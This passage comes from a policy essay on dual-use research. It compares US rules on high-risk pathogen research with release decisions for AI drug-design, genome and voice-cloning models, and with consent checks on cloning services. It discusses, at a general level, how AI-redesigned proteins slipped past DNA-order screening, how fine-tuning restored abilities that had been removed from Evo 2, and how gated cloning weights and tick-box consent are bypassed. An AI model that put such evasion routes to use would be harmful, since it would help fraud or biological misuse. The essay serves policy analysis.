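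The federal body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If it chose them at random, a false statement would have at most a 25% chance of being audited. A laboratory that made three false statements would have at most a $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, chance of having at least one audited. Because the whole institution could lose funding for five years, that may be enough to deter deliberate lying. The threat of an audit does less to prevent honest mistakes, which depend on how well researchers understand the definitions.

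The definitions leave much to judgement. The ban applies to projects that pose a "substantial risk" of producing the outcome, and review applies to those that "could potentially" produce it. The policy defines only the second, weaker standard, which is met when experts would consider the likelihood more than trivial. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. It is unclear how that benefit could justify a project that meets the definition of research the government says it will never fund.

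Agency guidance is supposed to fill these gaps, but the policy gives two deadlines for it, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Counting from 20 July, the first fell on 17 November 2026 and the second falls on 16 January 2027. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure and keeps all flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. In August the NIH also published a draft policy on laboratory safety. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the draft would extend rules written for genetic engineering to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The draft deals mainly with safe handling and does not resolve what counts as a substantial risk.

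### The case for the ban and the case against

The US government argues that some experiments could cause so much harm that no likely benefit would justify them. This is the first of three principles that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya set out in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The other two are that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks and that the government will hold them accountable. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office, adds that one standard will replace several complicated and subjective ones and that an independent body will review projects impartially.

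Independence is the strongest part of this case. Under the 2012 policy, an agency that had chosen to fund a project also judged whether it was too dangerous. The claim of clarity is weaker. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

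The American Society for Microbiology objects that the prohibited categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His alternative addresses only part of the government's concern, because better laboratories would reduce accidents but would do little to stop someone from misusing a published result. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection specialist Brenna Doran asks what gap the new federal body fills and who will choose its members.

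The 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 give some idea of how far an effect list can reach. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium by name from its list of agents, evidently because it was seen as less of a concern. Without such a list, a study of drug resistance in tuberculosis can look much like an attempt to create resistance.

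Unlike a list of known agents, a rule about harmful results can cover things that do not exist yet. The ban on "mirror organisms" is an example. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some biologists fear that immune systems could not fight them. Nobody has made one, so no list of known agents could have included them.

Some dangerous work remains outside all these rules. Laboratories that take no federal money need not comply, although the government encourages them to. Purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, is also exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Anyone who then applies for federal money to make the design in a laboratory comes under the policy. In 2024 the government encouraged institutions to review computer models that could directly enable such designs.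 The 2026 policy instead promises a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology.

### Models that design molecules and genomes

Computational work can raise dual-use problems before anyone enters a laboratory. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Its software generated possible medicines and used a toxicity-prediction model to avoid harmful ones. For a conference on weapons control, the researchers set the software to favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

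The company made none of the molecules, and its toxicity predictions may be wrong. Producing and using a chemical weapon would also require materials and skills that the software does not supply. The exercise still showed that a model built to recognise harm can help generate it. The company already had a generator of plausible molecules, and the predictor's scores steered it toward toxic ones. Speaker-similarity scores can guide voice cloning in the same way, as they did in Voxtral's training. A rule that treats every recognition model as safe would miss this use in both fields.

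Urbina and colleagues suggested offering such models through an API and sharing code and data on request. Hosted access protects against misuse by outsiders, but it still depends on the host's good judgement. In their own case, the software's owners were the ones who misused it, though only as an exercise.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners tried to remove a hazard from their Evo 2 model before training it. The model learned from DNA across all of life and can predict or generate genetic sequences, but its training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. As the developers had hoped, the finished model performed poorly on those viruses. They could therefore publish the weights openly in February 2025 without withholding any component or monitoring users.

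In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues partly restored the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on viral data. Their results on one practical test were modest, so the exclusion had some value, but an outsider could repeat the process because public databases contain many viral sequences. A speech developer could try a similar exclusion by training a synthesiser on only a few licensed voices, so that it never learned to imitate a stranger from a short sample. Outsiders would find replacement data even more easily in that case, because recorded speech is so widely available.

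Wittmann and colleagues dealt with the problem that the bird flu reviewers could not solve. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, they tested the software that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA. They found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some versions escaped the checks, and they worked with the suppliers to improve the software before publishing. The improved software caught most, but not all, of the versions likely to work.

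Other researchers needed the data to verify the findings and build better defences, but the same data could help someone evade a check. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were, and gave the sensitive tiers to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Applicants for access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The journal Science accepted this arrangement, so the public could read the paper while access to the most sensitive material stayed restricted.

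In 2012 the experts in Geneva doubted that anyone could build a system like this in time. Wittmann and colleagues had it ready when their paper came out and had chosen an outside organisation to run it. It is too early to know whether the system will withstand a dishonest applicant or a leak. It also suits a small group of specialists much better than a general audience. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of Whisper large-v3's 4.6 million monthly downloads would take about 770,000 hours a month, the work of nearly 5,000 full-time staff. Many downloads are automatic or repeated, but reviewing even a tenth of them individually would be impractical.

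### What carries over to speech models

A list of agents, like a list of modalities, is easy to check but can cover harmless work and miss work that needs review. A rule based only on agents would cover a harmless study of an anthrax vaccine, much as a modality rule covers preset voices. The 2012 list did not cover experiments on seasonal influenza, much as a modality rule misses speaker identification.

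A list of effects is closer to a list of capabilities, and it can apply to designs that nobody has thought of yet. But the tuberculosis projects show that it needs careful wording. A rule covering any model that "captures the characteristics of a voice" could include diarization and the encoders of many ordinary recognisers. The developer would also need to ask whether users could do serious harm with the result, and to give examples of what passes and fails, which the biosafety officers at the workshop had wanted.

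Biologists often have to predict whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous, because finding out means creating the virus, but speech developers can test a finished model before releasing it. They can give it recordings of a hundred consenting strangers and measure how closely it imitates them, and someone outside the company can repeat the test before release. This makes a vague standard like "substantial risk" harder to justify for speech models.

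Voice cloning can do much less harm than a dangerous pathogen. A pandemic can kill millions of people who had no contact with the laboratory, and researchers cannot ask all of them for consent. A cloned voice usually harms one person or company at a time, though a criminal can repeat the fraud and a fake recording of a politician may reach many voters. Harm on this scale makes a blanket ban on research hard to justify, especially when cloning gives some patients their voices back.

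Someone who reads a paper on a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable practical skill to copy the work, and may fail anyway, whereas someone who downloads a voice-cloning model has a working tool. The developer therefore loses more control at release, and a review afterwards is even less useful than it was for the bird flu papers. By release day, a developer may also be unable to separate preset voices from cloning, as with Voice Engine. A misuse review is most useful while engineers are still deciding how to divide the model.

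Governments also have less leverage over speech research. American officials can impose conditions on biologists because the government funds so much of their work. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral can build speech models without federal research grants, so threatening to withhold funding would achieve little. Some projects, such as WhisperSpeech, do use computing time donated by a public centre, which could require a misuse review in return. Any wider duty on companies would require legislation.

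Companies also lack the tradition of outside review that universities have built through their biosafety committees. A speech developer's own staff usually decide whether a model is safe to release, and their employer may profit if they approve it. The developer could adopt some of the 2024 policy's procedures without waiting for a law. It could appoint a small panel of people who did not work on the model and require them to consider whether a safer design would serve the same users. The panel would cost little compared with training the model, but managers could still overrule it.

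In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone looked at how biologists, computer-security specialists and research ethics boards handle risky work, and asked which of their practices machine-learning researchers could adopt. Synthetic media is audio, images, video or text that software has generated or altered. Biological laboratories have graded safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that developers could similarly grade access to their models by varying what they release, when and to whom.

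They argued that careful release takes work that individual researchers will often do badly or skip, so the field needs shared institutions to do it, though they did not recommend a particular rule for voice cloning or any other technology. The organisation that holds Wittmann's data is an example from biology. A similar body for speech research could give a withheld voice encoder to people who study clone detection or build aids for patients, so that each developer would not have to judge every applicant. It could manage a few hundred requests a year, but someone would still have to decide which models the general public can have.

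## Releasing one part of a model family and withholding another

Since at least 2023, speech developers have decided which models to release to the public, usually without an outside panel. Several have released speech recognition models or preset voices but withheld voice cloning. These decisions are the closest thing to a trial of split releases. Nobody can count the frauds a decision prevented, so most of the evidence is about how long the withheld capability stayed scarce.

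### Meta's two refusals

In May 2023 Meta published open models that recognised and produced speech in more than 1,100 languages. The next month it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a speaker from a two-second sample. Meta withheld the weights and code, citing the risk of misuse, but published a research paper, audio examples and a description of a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. Meta had already released speech synthesisers in May, so its restriction applied to voice cloning rather than to audio output in general.

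Meta withheld Voicebox but explained how it worked. Seven months later, Collabora released WhisperSpeech, an open voice-cloning model, though its quality was probably lower. Microsoft's small VibeVoice synthesiser, from December 2025, scored 0.695 for speaker similarity on a standard set of English recordings, according to its model card, compared with 0.662 for Voicebox. By then, withholding Voicebox protected little, but it may have delayed public access to the best voice cloning by a year or two.

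Meta's Chameleon was a single network that could take in and produce both text and images, but in June 2024 Meta released a version for researchers that produced only text, saying that risks remained. Within a month, researchers in Shanghai published Anole, a version of Chameleon that could generate images again after further training on about 6,000 pictures. The network had learned to generate images before Meta disabled image output. A single model that both recognizes and synthesizes speech would have the same weakness if it were released with its voice output disabled.

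### VibeVoice, August 2025 to January 2026

Microsoft released the VibeVoice synthesiser on 25 August 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices, each copied from a sample. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), listeners preferred it to strong open and commercial systems and found it more realistic. By Microsoft's own account, then, the release gave people something they could not already get. Microsoft released a larger version, with seven billion parameters, a day later.

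Microsoft had considered misuse before the release. The model card, which survives in another user's copy, prohibited both cloning anyone's voice without explicit, recorded consent and imitating people on live calls. It described an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark in every file. It also listed request logging to detect abuse, which works only for a hosted model.

The release lasted about ten days. By 4 September Microsoft had taken down the code and the models, according to a community copy of the project. The next day it restored the project page without the code and said that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. The page for the synthesiser, *VibeVoice-TTS*, now has the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions. The misuse could have been fraud, sexual recordings of real people or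 jokes with celebrity voices. Without knowing which, other developers can learn little from the episode about how quickly criminals adopt a new model.

In an early version of the notice, Microsoft said it would keep the project closed until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". No developer can guarantee that for a file on someone else's machine. Microsoft later replaced the sentence with a plain statement that it had removed the code.

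On 3 December Microsoft published the small real-time synthesiser, this time without the voice encoder. It said it supplied ready-made voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to produce the first words sooner. Anyone who needed a different voice could contact the team. Later that month Microsoft added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 English styles, which gave users more choice without letting them copy a particular person's voice.

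The recogniser followed on 21 January 2026, with open weights and fine-tuning instructions. In March it became part of Transformers, a widely used software library, which made it easier to build into other products. Microsoft's project page now offers recognition freely and synthesis with preset voices but no voice encoder, and it marks the original synthesiser as disabled.

Microsoft arrived at this seemingly considered policy in the wrong order. It released the capability that was easiest to misuse first, then a synthesiser with preset voices. The opposite order would have let it see how people used the safer model before it released the riskier one. The recogniser may not have been ready in August, but nothing about the preset-voice design required Microsoft to publish the cloning model first.

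### What remains of the withdrawn synthesiser

Microsoft removed the code but left some of the weights available. In August 2026, a year after the release, its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face still offered the smaller of the two original synthesis models as a 5.4-gigabyte download. The project page marks the demonstration as disabled but links to the model.

| Part of VibeVoice | From Microsoft | From other people |
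|---|---|---|
| Original synthesis code | Removed in September 2025 | A community copy, with added training code |
| 1.5B synthesis weights | Still downloadable in August 2026 | Copies on Hugging Face |
| Large (7B) synthesis weights | Disabled | Re-uploads, still online in August 2026 |
| Real-time synthesiser | Available without the voice encoder | Copies on Hugging Face |
| Recogniser | Available | Included in the Transformers library |

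Volunteers made the community copy on 4 September, before Microsoft had explained the withdrawal. Its maintainers added support for the real-time model and unofficial code for adapting VibeVoice to a new language or voice. They also added a setting that switches cloning off, which helps someone who wants to build a harmless product but does not stop anyone else from cloning voices.

The larger model has spread in the same way. One user who re-uploaded it thanks another for an earlier re-upload, so people are now making copies from other copies. The hosting company Replicate also runs the synthesiser for customers who do not want to install anything. In April 2026, its *microsoft/vibevoice* page listed a price of about ten cents a run and showed only 770 runs. That suggests few people looked for VibeVoice there, but the count does not measure use of downloaded copies.

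The MIT licence made these copies lawful. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts the community project, and could perhaps have found a reason under GitHub's terms of service to remove it, but it could not have removed the copies on private computers. Taking down the official code probably discouraged casual users, who might not search for a replacement or trust one from a stranger. It delayed anyone determined to clone a voice by a few minutes at most.

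The remaining weights also weaken the real-time model's safeguard, because anyone who wanted to clone a voice could still download the older model from Microsoft. A developer that withholds a component has to check everything else it has published, including models it now considers obsolete.

### Kyutai changes its mind

Kyutai decided to withhold one model before releasing anything. Its synthesiser of July 2025 takes a voice from a ten-second sample, but the laboratory kept back the model that converts the sample into an embedding. Kyutai (2025) announced that this was to prevent abuse, and specified on its project page that it wanted to ensure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually". In place of cloning, it supplied hundreds of voices, mostly from public research datasets, and invited people to donate their own.

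This was a sensible compromise for someone building a voice assistant, but it came late as a defence against fraud, because the start-up Sesame had already published its own voice-cloning model, CSM, openly that March. In a comparison on English news articles, which Kyutai reports on the same project page, CSM's clones scored 82.5 for speaker similarity and Kyutai's scored 77.1. Kyutai's model read the script more accurately, getting 2.8% of the words wrong compared with 5.5% for CSM. That accuracy would matter to a company producing audiobooks, but less to a fraudster, who needs only one good voicemail and can generate it again if a word is wrong.

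Six months later, Kyutai released voice cloning after all, in Pocket TTS on 13 January 2026. The model has only 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop, about six times faster than real time on a recent MacBook Air. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page says users can clone "any audio sample" when they run the model locally, and that they can install it with a single command.

Kyutai published two versions of *Pocket TTS*, one with voice cloning and one without. Anyone can download the version without cloning. To get the other, users have to share their contact details and accept conditions, including a ban on imitating people without their explicit and lawful consent. Kyutai also states in the model card that it accepts no liability for users who break the rules.

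Kyutai has not explained why concern for consent led it to withhold cloning in July but only to ask for a promise in January. Competition may be one reason, since several open models could clone voices by then. Kyutai may also have wanted to help people who are losing their voices. In February 2026 it presented a speaking aid for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses muscles, including those used for speech. Either would be a respectable reason, but the change is not evidence that the danger had passed.

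The gate did not deter many people. In April 2026, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection on Hugging Face showed 32,600 downloads of the gated version, which includes cloning, and 35,800 of the version without it. These counts do not measure preferences very well, because they include automatic downloads and the software can fetch parts of the version without cloning even when somebody wants the gated one.

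People can also bypass the gate. A project called OpenEnsemble re-published the English cloning weights so that its users could install them "without the upstream access gate". Its *pocket-tts* page repeats Kyutai's ban on cloning without consent, but people who download the weights there give Kyutai no contact details. The page cites the model's licence, which permits redistribution as long as the copy credits Kyutai, so Kyutai cannot insist that everyone who downloads the weights identify themselves.

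Even openly advertised uses may conflict with the ban. Kyutai's documentation lists community projects built on Pocket TTS, including one that lets players of the video game Hogwarts Legacy talk to any named character in the original voice. Actors recorded those voices, and a user who ticks a box promising to obtain consent has not necessarily asked them.

Publishing a version without voice cloning is still useful. A company can build a reading app on it without accidentally giving customers a cloning tool, and an employer or school can install it with less worry. However, this helps people who want to avoid misuse, and they are not the main source of it.

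### Mistral holds back an encoder, then everything

Mistral's public release of Voxtral TTS in March 2026 has preset voices and no encoder, much like Kyutai's first synthesiser, although Mistral's paying customers can clone voices. Kyutai said it was protecting people's voices, whereas Mistral said in its announcement only that an open model "with several reference voices" is available. In its research paper, Mistral presents cloning as a feature without noting that the public files lack it.

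Mistral had a plausible commercial reason to withhold the encoder. In blind comparisons reported in *Voxtral TTS*, listeners preferred Mistral's voice clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of cases, excluding ties. When each company used its own preset voices, the figure was 58.3%. Mistral gave away the preset voices and charged for cloning, where its lead was larger. It may also have worried about fraud, but the missing encoder alone is not enough to infer a safety policy.

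Mistral's licence has a similar ambiguity. Earlier Voxtral models, which process speech but do not produce it, came with a licence that allows commercial use. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that the synthesiser's licence forbids it, and businesses have to pay for the hosted service. In its model card, Mistral attributes this split by modality to the recordings used for the preset voices, some of which carry the same restriction. The only stated reason for treating the synthesiser differently is therefore copyright, not the risk of impersonation.

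Outsiders have since reported working around the missing encoder. Most users may not have cared that it was missing, since the model card at one point showed about 87,000 downloads in a month even though the model officially supports only preset voices.

Mistral published nothing for download with the next generation, Voxtral 3, which it launched on 20 October 2026. The release consists of four models that transcribe or speak, and software for building telephone agents. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), an article on a French site that tests AI products, checked the licences and found that none of the four models was open. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* announcement advertises self-deployment, presumably under a contract, but an ordinary developer has to use the company's API.

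If Mistral had closed Voxtral 3 because of voice cloning, it could have kept publishing the recognisers. Mistral closed them too, which suggests a business decision, as did OpenAI's withholding of transcription models. Mistral has not said this was its reason, and the release does not prove it. Researchers who relied on the open Voxtral recognisers have still lost future improvements, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the dangers of transcription.

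Mistral deprecated Voxtral TTS, the older synthesiser, on 31 October, seven months after launch, and directed customers to its successor. Mistral's documentation still listed the open weights in December. A company can eventually shut down a hosted model, leaving customers without the voices they were using, but anyone who has downloaded Voxtral TTS can keep using it as long as they have a suitable computer.

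### Developers who publish cloning

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, took the opposite approach in January 2026. Its Qwen team published a family of speech recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, and a family of synthesisers, Qwen3-TTS, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The synthesisers include models with preset voices and models that clone a voice from a user's recording.

*Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) recommends the smaller Qwen3-TTS model for home voice assistants. It speaks ten languages, and its weights take up 2.5 gigabytes. A version made by outsiders needs about 1.9 gigabytes and can run without a graphics processor. The licence permits commercial use, so a business can build a product on the model without negotiating with Alibaba. Such a licence is attractive to a company that wants developers to adopt its models.

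Neuphonic, which sells voice software that runs on phones and other devices, argues for openness more directly. On its *NeuTTS* page, it complains that the best voice AI has been "locked behind web APIs for too long" and offers instant voice cloning on the user's own device. This is also an advertisement, but the complaint has some force, because a hosted service costs money for every sentence, fails without a connection and receives all the text its customers want read aloud.

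Privacy is the best of these reasons. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with ALS who uses a laptop to record their voice before it deteriorates and keeps the clone in a private file. The article exaggerates in claiming that cloning had always meant sending audio to someone else's servers, because open models had offered local cloning for two years. Its main point still holds, because patients may reasonably object to a company storing their voice, and they need the clone to work for years after the company has moved on to other products.

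The patient's case does not quite require a developer to publish cloning for everyone, though. With a design like Kyutai's first synthesiser, the developer could check that the patient had agreed, create the embedding once and send it back. The patient could then run the public model at home indefinitely. They would have to trust the developer with one sample, and somebody would have to pay for the checks. Microsoft's invitation to contact the team about custom voices could have worked this way, but this arrangement is slow for thousands of patients and does not help anyone who will not share a recording.

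An easier argument to make for openness is that other people have already published cloning models. Each developer finds this persuasive when deciding alone, and all of them end up worse off if they would have preferred that everyone hold back. But the argument is right about the immediate consequences. One more model of average quality changes little for a fraudster in late 2026, and a developer who withholds it cannot bring back the situation of 2023.

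### How good the free models are

If the withheld models were much better than the free ones, a fraudster using a free one would still get worse results. The table gives a rough comparison, using speaker-similarity scores for English from developers' own tests. Scores can be compared only within a row, because each developer used different recordings and its own measuring software.

| Who ran or reported the test | Cloning withheld or hosted | Cloning free to download |
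|---|---|---|
| Kyutai, July 2025 | Kyutai TTS 77.1; ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 57.4 | CSM 82.5; Chatterbox 70.3 |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Seed-TTS 0.762; VibeVoice real-time model 0.633 | MaskGCT 0.714; CosyVoice 2 0.652 |
| Mistral, March 2026 | Voxtral TTS 0.786; ElevenLabs v3 0.484 | None tested |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, never published the weights of its Seed-TTS model. In Microsoft's comparison, Seed-TTS leads the best free model by a small margin. In Kyutai's comparison, a free model comes first, and both free models beat the commercial service. Neither comparison shows a wide lead that withholding weights could protect.

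The scores don't always match listeners' judgments. ElevenLabs does badly in both tests that include it, yet listeners in the experiments described earlier mistook its clones for the real person most of the time. The measuring software evidently detects differences that people ignore, or misses qualities that they notice. Mistral's team found the same problem when ElevenLabs' older, faster model beat its newer one on most automatic measures, while listeners preferred the newer one.

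Listening tests favor the hosted models somewhat more, at least for preset voices. In Mistral's own evaluation, its model won only 35% to 37% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, reported in September that Google had launched two newer systems. Such rankings reward expressive, natural delivery, which matters more for an audiobook than for imitating a frightened relative who shouts a few words over a bad line.

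Results also depend on the language. Listeners preferred Voxtral's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash in 88% of Spanish comparisons but only 49% of Dutch ones, though the test used just two speakers per language. Fraudsters working in Spanish and Dutch might therefore rank the same tools differently. Withholding a model could still make a real difference for languages that no open model covers.

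None of these tests measures how often a clone would persuade someone who knows the speaker, which matters most. Persuading that person probably doesn't require the best available quality. If a free model is already good enough, a better commercial one makes the fraud more convenient and polished but adds few victims. Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, the leading free models are probably good enough in English, at least for short recordings.

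### What withholding achieves

Withholding a model delays public access to its capabilities longest when the developer is well ahead. Meta was well ahead with Voicebox in 2023, and ByteDance may have been with Seed-TTS a year later. Kyutai was not ahead in speaker similarity in July 2025, so withholding could add little delay. A developer can estimate its lead before release by testing its model against the best free ones on the same voices. If the difference is small, keeping the model private mainly affects who gets blamed for misuse.

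The time gained by withholding a model is valuable only if others use it to prepare. Banks could have used 2023 and 2024 to abandon voice checks, and families could have agreed on safe words, and some did. But a developer that withholds a model cannot control whether others prepare, and Meta announced Voicebox without giving a date by which they should be ready.

A similar calculation applies to the number of people a decision stops. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new cloning model, and 950 of them would use another one if the developer withheld it. Withholding it would then stop 50 people from cloning voices. Nobody knows what proportion would really switch, but it must depend on how easily people can find and install the alternatives. Pocket TTS has probably raised that proportion, because people can now run it on a laptop with a single command.

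Honest users can also switch to substitutes, which accounts of the drawbacks of withholding often leave out. If free substitutes are good enough to make withholding useless against fraud, they are usually good enough for a game developer or a language teacher too. The drawbacks and benefits of withholding therefore shrink together, though not equally. A criminal can ignore a non-commercial licence or use a copy of doubtful origin, while a hospital cannot, so such restrictions limit careful users more.

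How much withholding hinders a misuser has also changed. In 2023, someone without a hosted account might have had to assemble a cloning system from research code. Removing VibeVoice's official code briefly made misuse harder, until the community version supplied an installation guide and a graphical interface. A missing encoder is a bigger obstacle because most people cannot train a replacement, but someone who wants to copy a neighbour's voice can use a different model.

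A developer may also withhold cloning because it doesn't want to take part in fraud, even if withholding it prevents no harm. A pharmacist may likewise refuse to sell a poison that is available across the street. Microsoft's withdrawal makes some sense for this reason, but even by this standard it only partly succeeded. The copies still carry the VibeVoice name, Replicate lists the model under Microsoft's name, and the company still distributes the 1.5B weights itself.

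The strongest practical argument for withholding at first is that a developer can release a capability later but cannot undo a release. Kyutai published preset voices, waited six months and then added cloning. If it had seen serious abuse of other models in the meantime, it could have kept cloning private. Microsoft no longer had that option after 25 August. Waiting does hurt patients and others who would have used the model during those months, and it is a poor reason to put off the decision forever. But where a developer can separate preset voices from cloning, releasing the preset voices first has relatively few drawbacks and lets it decide about cloning later.

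## Consent checks, watermarks and monitoring

A developer that offers voice cloning only from its own servers can control who uses it and how. This protects people only if the developer exercises that control, and in early 2025 most of the services in one well-known test hardly checked whose voice a customer was copying.

### Six cloning services in 2025

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), found that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly accessible audio with those four companies' products, which had no technical mechanism to ensure that the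 speaker had agreed. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. The testers used existing recordings of a colleague and only had to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or make a similar declaration.

A tick box may remind an honest customer to ask permission, but it does not hinder a fraudster who is willing to lie. Descript also required a recorded statement of consent, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass. In testimony to the US Senate that May, Consumer Reports criticised services that did not collect information identifying their customers. Without that information, a company that discovers a fraudulent clone may be unable to tell the police who made it.

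Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, though in July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced a complaint alleging that Speechify still relied on little more than a tick box. By August, Speechify was already tightening its checks.

### How a consent check works

A stronger check has five steps.

1. The service issues a sentence for the speaker to read. A new sentence each time is better than a fixed one, because an old recording will not contain it.
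2. The speaker reads the sentence aloud, preferably straight into a microphone.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the service compares the transcript with the sentence it issued.
4. Speaker verification compares the voice in that recording with the voice in the sample that the customer wants to clone. If their speaker embeddings are similar enough, the service makes the clone.
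5. The service keeps a record of the consent, so that it has something to examine if the speaker later complains.

The third step confirms that someone agreed, and the fourth confirms that the voice is theirs. Both are recognition tasks, so here recognition helps protect people from having their voices synthesized without their consent.

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at PatientDesk AI, a company that sells Turkish speech software. The service picks a sentence from about three million combinations, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it. PatientDesk checks the words with a fine-tuned version of Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI gave away in 2022. The company also refuses to synthesise any sentence that a speaker has been assigned but has not yet read, so people can't use its own cloning tool to pass the check.

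The company applies all this only to its "professional" clones, which it makes by training on one to five minutes of speech. For an "instant" clone, made from a short sample, the customer only has to declare that the speaker has consented. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to close it. Professional clones resemble the speaker more closely, with a similarity score of 0.77 compared with 0.66 for instant clones, but an instant clone may be good enough for a short voicemail.

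### Gemini's voice replication

Google added voice cloning, which it calls voice replication, to its Gemini speech models on 23 September 2026. Constantin reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (2026) that a customer must supply a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the owner of the voice. Google's system checks that the two recordings match before it creates the clone. Constantin mentions the feature only for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, but Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, also lists it for the cheaper Flash-Lite model.

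A customer can store the cloned voice with Google or receive a temporary key that works for seven days. Google deletes a stored voice after a year without use. Each project can store up to 200 voices, including voices that customers create from text descriptions. This limit makes it harder to clone hundreds of people from one account, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from imitating a single chief executive.

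*Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio, its web tool for developers, in places including the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois. Google may be avoiding local laws on biometric data. If so, the speaker match may be part of the legal problem, because a service has to analyse a person's voice to confirm their consent.

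Google's consent check resembles its competitors'. Microsoft requires a recorded statement for its Azure personal voices and uses it to verify that the speaker is the person in the training recordings. OpenAI provides a fixed sentence in each of 16 languages and lets a customer reuse one consent recording for several attempts at a voice. Reuse is convenient for an actor who wants to try a better microphone, but a reused recording is weaker evidence that the actor is present and agrees at the time of the new attempt.

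Google also offers more than 2,000 ready-made voices and lets customers design one from a description. A company that wants a distinctive audiobook narrator therefore has little reason to clone a real person's voice. A developer that offers good alternatives can be stricter with the customers who still ask for cloning.

### Speechify's change and Hugging Face's gate

Speechify used to accept a developer's declaration that a speaker had consented to voice cloning, which the developer made by sending the speaker's full name and email address through its API. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new process. The developer requests a single-use phrase that expires quickly, and the speaker records it. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks it against the phrase and keeps the recording as the consent record. It rejects the request if the speaker misreads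 the phrase, the voice does not match the sample, or the recording is unusable.

Speechify initially checked only the words of the consent phrase, so an account holder could read it on the speaker's behalf. In August 2026 it announced in Speechify's *API*, a changelog entry, that it had begun comparing the voices too. On 23 September the company switched off the old form, which allowed cloning without a check, for every customer. It did not give its usual 12 months' notice because it considered such cloning a "safety liability". Its notice does not mention the complaint from July. Voices that customers had already cloned still work, so some clones in use today may have been made with only a name and an email address as evidence of consent.

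PatientDesk deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training and never stores the speaker embeddings. Speechify keeps the consent recording, which helps if somebody disputes a clone but could also be stolen. OpenAI will not create custom voices for customers under its "Zero Data Retention" terms, so a hospital that insists on those terms cannot use the feature.

Hugging Face's "voice consent gate", proposed in October 2025, clones a voice from the same recording in which the speaker gives consent, so the service needs no speaker match. A language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. In one, the speaker consents to cloning with a named model. The other, on a topic such as the weather, adds a wider variety of vowels and consonants. The system clones the voice after a speech recogniser confirms the words. An alternative version lets customers upload a different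 sample, which makes a speaker match necessary again.

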